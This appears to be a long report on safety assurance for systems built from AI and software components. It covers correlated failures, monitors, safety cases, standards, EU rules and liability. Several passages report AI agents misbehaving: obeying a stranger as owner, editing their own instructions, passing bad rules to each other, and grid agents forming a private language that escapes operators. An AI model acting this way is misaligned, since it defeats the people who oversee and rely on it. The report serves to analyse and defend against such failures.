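Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, looked for harms that could spread through a whole society. They work at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute. They collected risks from earlier research and wrote two scenarios, one about an electricity grid run partly by AI agents and one about welfare offices. The evidence for their risks varies a great deal:

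| Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Traders copy each other until prices lose touch with real costs | Data from energy markets during oil price swings and crises, not from AI agents in particular |
| Pricing programs keep prices high without an agreement | Allegations in a US court case about rents, and a simulation of car-charging prices |
| Agents use up a resource they share | A simulated test of 15 language models |
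| A small group of agents changes the behaviour of all the others | An experiment in which agents had to agree on names |
| Different kinds of trading agents make an energy market chaotic | A constructed scenario |
| Grid agents develop a private language, and operators lose control | Experiments show that such languages develop; the loss of control is a scenario |
| Welfare agents pass on a label of "high risk" until it becomes permanent | A constructed scenario, based partly on a real Dutch system for detecting fraud |

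The energy-market data come from real markets, but they do not show that AI agents would copy each other as people do. The tests of language models are more relevant. In the test with a shared resource, even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. But the models were playing a game, with no real money or electricity at stake.

The scenarios are still useful as a list of hazards. They describe how each step could lead to the next, so a grid operator can look for the first steps, but they provide no basis for estimating how likely the last step is.

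### Rules, labels, entry checks and limits

Designers have four main ways to make a system safer when they do not control all its parts.

Of the four, only **shared rules of conduct**, such as RSS, work without anyone deciding who may take part. They work best when the rules refer to things that can be measured. Cars can measure distance and speed, but an agent often cannot tell who is giving it instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent accepted a stranger as its owner. A rule such as "take orders only from your owner" is of little use until agents can reliably establish identity. Shapira and colleagues discuss proposals for identifiers that link each agent to a responsible person, and for shared protocols that would also let owners report incidents and undo harmful actions.

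**Declared labels** let a designer apply information flow rules to tools that others wrote, provided an independent body certifies the labels. Each certificate should cover one version of the tool, because an update can add a new way to send data. Certifying tools one at a time does not show which tools are dangerous together.

**Checks when a part joins** can cover combinations of parts. Before admitting a new agent, a platform's operator can apply Spera's criterion for unsafe coalitions to the resulting group. Each new part also changes the environment of the others, so the operator has to check that their assumptions still hold. Suppose a car that can brake at 10 m/s² joins a convoy whose members keep 29.35 m apart because they assume that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s². Even if the new car is excellent, the car behind it now needs a gap of 34.35 m.

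An entry check becomes outdated when a part changes. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit their own operating instructions, so an agent that was harmless when checked could later follow different rules. The operator therefore has to prevent such edits or repeat the check after each one. Someone must also control which parts join the system. A company can do this for its own platform, and regulators can do it for new car models, but nobody checks each car as it joins a motorway.

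**Limits on the number and speed of interactions** can be set without foreseeing what will go wrong. If the two agents had needed an owner's approval after every 100 messages, the nine-day conversation would have stopped early. Waymo could stop sending cars into a district once 20 requests there had gone unanswered. Such limits give people time to intervene, but they do not prevent harm caused by a single message, such as the one that passed on the bad rules.

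Limits on messages can also cause failures. Darius and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents that could not communicate had to pass through a narrow gap between two rooms, and they often blocked each other. A designer who limits messages therefore has to allow enough for the agents to take turns, and should let urgent ones through, such as a warning that another agent has started to follow an outsider's rules.

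## What evidence about components proves about the system

A manufacturer that buys a detector, or a platform operator that admits a new agent, usually has test results for that component alone. How much those results prove about the whole system depends on whether the component tends to fail at the same time as the others.

Suppose an agent must get three steps right to complete a task, and it gets each step right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, it completes the task 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. Even at 99% per step, it completes a 20-step task only about 82% of the time.

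Redundant components are more reliable together than a single one, because the system fails only if all of them fail. Suppose a vehicle has two detectors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and it brakes if either reports one. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if 5% of misses have a cause that affects both detectors, such as glare, both miss about one obstacle in 20,000 (0.05 × 1/1,000), which is about 50 times as often. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and better detectors would not reduce them unless they also coped with glare.

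Without assuming independence, we can say that the agent's three steps all succeed between 70% and 90% of the time. The rate is 70% if no two errors ever occur in the same run, and 90% if the errors always occur together. Under the same conditions, the two detectors could fail together anywhere from never to once in 1,000. Testing components individually therefore tells us a fair amount about how reliable a sequence of steps is, but very little about how much protection a backup adds.

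### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the output is chosen by vote. This works best if programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

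Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment and then ran on a million more. In those runs, six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

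Two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 of the million tests. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened in about 126 tests. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The specification was clear on this point, so improving it would not have helped. The shared faults also involved programs from both universities.

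Voting would still have helped. By our calculation from the published counts, at least two versions in an average group of three would have failed on about 37 of the million tests. An average single version failed on about 700, so voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the versions had failed independently, at least two of the three would have failed on only about one test.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one small problem and did not show that N-version programming fails in general. Some supporters of the method disputed the findings, which prompted *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Hatton partially replicated the experiment with a different problem, also found that failures were not independent, and later showed that several versions can still be worth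 having.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies now use language models to check other models' work, often choosing models from different providers in the hope that their errors will differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

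Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because good models mostly fail on hard ones, which may have one wrong answer that models are especially likely to choose. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by measuring how likely other models were to choose each wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more errors than chance would explain.

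Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. Pairs whose answers to open-ended questions differed most in meaning still shared errors as often as pairs whose answers differed least. They predicted shared errors better by measuring how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten the other's, after adjusting for character frequency. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs by this measure to 0.086 for the least similar. This is a correlation among existing models, so it does not show that making models write differently would make them fail differently.

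*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Votes from six judges with an average correlation of 0.44 provide about as much evidence as two independent votes, according to a standard formula: 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open models was only 0.07. But the smaller models make more errors, so adding them to a vote does not always make it more accurate.

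In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provided no way to identify which model was right.

Correlations between pairs of components can also understate the risk that many components fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 leading models it tested were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than the pairwise correlations predicted. Apparently, no current model can answer some questions correctly, so no method of choosing among the models' answers would help with those questions.

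The evidence on programs written by language models resembles Knight and Leveson's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a study in which voting among three such programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also describes another in which combining models achieved less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently.

A designer who uses one model to check another needs to know how often the checker catches that particular model's mistakes. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action once in 1,000 tasks, and a checker misses 1% of harmful actions in a standard test. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected harmful action in 100,000 tasks. But if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent and misses half of the agent's harmful actions, the true rate is one in 2,000.

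### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming independent failures. It requires a complex component A and a "possibly perfect" backup B, meaning one so simple that it may contain no critical fault. In the automated vehicle, A could be the detector and planner, and B a Simplex-style monitor with its own laser scanner.

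Let p_A be the probability that A fails when the vehicle needs to brake, and p_B the probability that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail to brake. The argument has three steps:

1. The vehicle can hit the obstacle only if A fails on this occasion and B is imperfect.
2. A may fail because this obstacle is hard to see. But whether B contains a fault does not depend on which obstacle the vehicle happens to meet.
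3. Once we know p_A and p_B, the two events are therefore independent, and the probability of a collision is at most p_A × p_B.

If B were another complex detector, the second step would not work. An obstacle that A misses is probably a difficult one, so B would be more likely than usual to miss it too. The argument avoids this problem with the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

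Engineers do not know p_A and p_B exactly, and both components might share a mistaken requirement or a damaged part. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for common causes, so the bound becomes approximately C + p_A × p_B. In their example, A fails once in 1,000 demands, B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and C is 1 in 100,000:

0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands.

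If engineers improved p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000 because of C. After a certain point, further work on either component barely lowers the total, and engineers should look for shared causes. For the vehicle, one such cause might be a requirement that both designs ignore anything lower than 30 cm.

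The weakest part of the argument is the value of p_B. Engineers can support a low value with a formal proof, thorough analysis and tests without failures, and Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. But they acknowledge that nobody has experience in estimating such probabilities, so the value is a judgement. A single failure in final testing also invalidates the claim, because a component that has failed was not perfect. A neural network that recognises pedestrians could not plausibly serve as B.

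The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so the requirement was only that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

A monitor also needs the authority to act. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the system gave control to the one it judged healthier, which had lost the ability to send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers chose this rule to avoid false warnings,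 which are a drawback of adding a monitor. In the vehicle, a faulty monitor could brake hard on a clear road with a lorry behind, so engineers have to estimate that risk separately.

### How much testing a low failure rate requires

Testing alone can establish only moderately low failure rates. If a system fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, engineers need this chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/λ hours of testing without a failure.

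| Target: at most one failure in | Failure-free testing needed | Running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 3.4 years |
| 1 million hours | 3 million hours | 342 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

The last target applies to aircraft functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Littlewood and Rushby explain its origin using a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each of these can happen only about once in a billion hours to keep the expected total across the fleet to about one.

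A fleet of 10,000 vehicles would need 34 years to complete such a test. The engineers would have to start again after any software change that could affect the result. The test conditions must also match real use.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers cannot avoid a test lasting billions of hours by testing two redundant components for a much shorter time and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying the rates assumes that the components fail independently, which no experiment can establish at such low rates. To show that two components fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to observe the pair for billions of hours.

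Aviation relies heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software. Littlewood and Rushby interpret this as evidence that the software probably contains no critical fault, which they find more plausible than a fault that causes a failure only once in a billion hours. Engineers have no comparable evidence for learned components.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A vehicle's designers may have a proof about the brake controller, tests of the detector and a judgement about the monitor. A safety case is a structured argument that uses such evidence to support the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe how to build one. They work at the University of York, which first issued the guidance in 2022. SACE has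 eight stages, which might produce the following for the automated vehicle:

| Stage | Result for the vehicle |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Daylight, dry roads, at most 20 m/s |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | An obstacle in the path; a lorry close behind |
| 3. Safe operating concept | The vehicle keeps at least its stopping distance from obstacles |
| 4. Safety requirements | Reports at 60 m; brakes that act within 0.5 s |
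| 5. Design | A detector, planner and brake controller with separate processor time |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Missed obstacles, which a monitor with its own sensor should catch |
| 7. Operation outside the context | When fog appears, the vehicle slows down and stops somewhere safe |
| 8. Verification | Tests and proofs for each requirement |

The top-level claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operating life. SACE splits this into one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it. A vehicle that isn't meant to drive in fog therefore still needs a safety argument for fog.

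Within the context, engineers work down through the levels of the design, supporting every requirement at each level with direct evidence, an argument about the next level down, or both. For "the vehicle stops in time", they could test the complete vehicle on a track. They could also show that the detector reports at 60 m, that the brakes need 50 m, and that together these guarantee the stop. At each level, they must also show that the design has not introduced new dangerous failures, such as the detector using processor time that the planner needs.

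SACE also calls for separate arguments for having confidence in the operating context, the list of hazardous scenarios and other key parts of the safety case, because the rest of the case covers only what these parts include.

The guidance assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined, does not cover groups of cooperating autonomous systems, and covers only work done before the system enters service. It also leaves the development of components to other documents, which for learned components means AMLAS, also from York. But Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, acknowledge that neither the guidance nor AMLAS explains in detail how to write good requirements for a learned component or how to trace them back to the system's requirements. The guidance is therefore least specific about the detector,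 the component with the weakest evidence.

### A template for AI systems

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that the traditional method assumes too much for systems such as language models. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, there is often no agreed correct answer to test against, and the model's supplier may update it without telling the company that uses it. Their template keeps the traditional division into claims, arguments and evidence, and sorts each into types suited to AI. For the calendar agent, part of a case might look like this:

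- **Claim:** The agent never sends private details of an event to someone who may not see them.
- **Argument:** Every email passes through a program that checks its labels, and the agent cannot send email any other way.
- **Evidence:** A proof that the program follows its rules, and an audit of a sample of labels.

Lee and colleagues would call this a constraint-based claim. They also include claims about capability, such as a claim that a model cannot help with a certain kind of cyberattack. Developers usually support such a claim by testing the model, so the evidence weakens if someone later finds a better way to draw out its abilities.

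When developers have no correct answer to test against, they can argue that a system is no worse than what it replaces. This is practical, but Lee and colleagues note that the older system may never have been certified either. A comparison can also hide a change in how errors are spread. Suppose 100 assistants each send one harmful email a year, and a company replaces them with an agent that sends 90 harmful emails in one afternoon. The annual total is lower, but nobody has time to notice the first error and prevent the rest.

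Lee and colleagues want software to update the case automatically as new test results arrive, which would help companies keep track of versions. But software that replaces an old number with a new one may not detect that the argument no longer holds, for example because a developer has since trained the model on the test questions.

### When the detector changes

Suppose engineers retrain the vehicle's detector to recognise more kinds of obstacle. With contracts between the components, they can keep much of the old safety case:

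| Part of the braking argument | After retraining |
|---|---|
| The detector reports obstacles at 60 m in daylight | Test again |
| False alarms are rare enough | Test again |
| The detector processes each image in 0.07 s | Measure again |
| The planner commands braking within 0.3 s of a report | Keep, if the reports have the same format and flicker no more than before |
| The brake controller achieves 5 m/s² within 0.2 s | Keep |
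| The vehicle needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s | Keep |
| The separate monitor detects obstacles of a given height | Keep |
| The detector and monitor rarely fail together | Test again |

The last row is easy to overlook because neither the monitor nor its proof has changed. Suppose the old detector missed mostly dark objects, which a laser scanner can usually detect, and the new one misses mostly low objects, which the scanner also misses. The vehicle may become less safe even though the new detector makes fewer errors overall.

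The repeated tests also need new data. If the engineers retrained the network on the obstacles it had missed in the old tests, passing those tests again would prove little. To support the same 99.9% guarantee, they again need about 3,000 obstacles that the network has never seen.

If the new detector guaranteed reports only at 55 m, the engineers would recalculate the top speed on a dry road, which would fall from 22.1 to 21.1 m/s, but they would not have to repeat the brake tests. Without contracts, they would have to treat the changed vehicle as a new one. A company whose agent depends on someone else's language model may not know when the model changes, so it should use a fixed version or require notice before every update.

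### How approval treats parts

Approval systems differ in how much they let evidence about a component count when it is used in a new system. Aviation regulators certify only complete aircraft and engines, as Rushby described in 2011, so applicants must show that the combination people will fly is safe.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a part before knowing which vehicle will use it. The standard calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle and develops the part to requirements based on them. The vehicle manufacturer must then check that the assumptions are true of its design. For example, a supplier could develop the 60 m detector for vehicles that travel at up to 22 m/s, and the maker of the 25 m/s coach would discover the mismatch by reading that assumption.

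This is an assume-guarantee contract in all but name, so it too depends on the supplier writing down every relevant assumption.

ISO 26262 mainly covers malfunctions, but a neural network can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses such failures for AI in road vehicles. It covers how developers derive safety requirements for an AI component, choose and check its data, and argue from the evidence that the component is safe enough. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the complete product and lists topics the case must address. It does not set a minimum performance or prescribe road tests, so two compliant vehicles may differ greatly in how safely they drive.

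### Supplier duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties on the provider of a complete system. For uses that it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, Article 25 requires the provider and its component suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Under separate rules that have applied since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on those models.

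These duties help a provider learn about a component but do not require the supplier to guarantee anything about its behaviour. A useful agreement would also record the component's assumptions and guarantees, the version covered, and how much notice the supplier will give before an update.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even then, they will not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules.

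Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the Act can handle incidents involving several systems. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the European Commission's draft guidelines on this duty for assuming that each incident is a single event caused by one system. They pointed to German fuel prices, which rose as pricing programs reacted to each other without any agreement. They asked the Commission to cover harm that builds up through interactions and to let outsiders such as researchers report it.

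The Act's text is broader than the draft they describe, since it defines a serious incident as one that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to. That could include a system that was one of several causes. But a provider must report only once it has established a causal link to its own system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If two companies' agents cause harm together, each company may find nothing wrong in its own records. The critics' point is therefore strongest where nobody can see the whole interaction, and reports from outsiders would help there. Their fuel example is weaker because the Act does not list fuel pricing as a high-risk use, and better reporting guidelines would not change that.

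### Who pays when agents combine

Liability law faces a similar difficulty. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan considers an agent from one company that passes work to a second company's agent, which calls a third's. American product liability law generally distinguishes the supplier of a part from the company that assembles the product. Srinivasan argues that this distinction assumes fixed parts, whereas an agent may choose which other agents to use while it works. It is then unclear whether the first agent's developer assembled anything.

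Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law stops all three companies from using that defense, but it does not settle how they should share the cost.

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handover between agents, including each agent's instructions, outputs and developer. She also suggests that lawmakers could presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. This would give that developer a reason to check which agents its own agent may call. Logs would be most useful together with contracts, because a court could then see whether an agent broke its guarantee or another agent broke the assumption behind it. If every agent did what its developer promised, the log would still show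 how the harm happened, but there would be no broken promise to find.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either. A court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A component could therefore be defective in law even if it met its specification.
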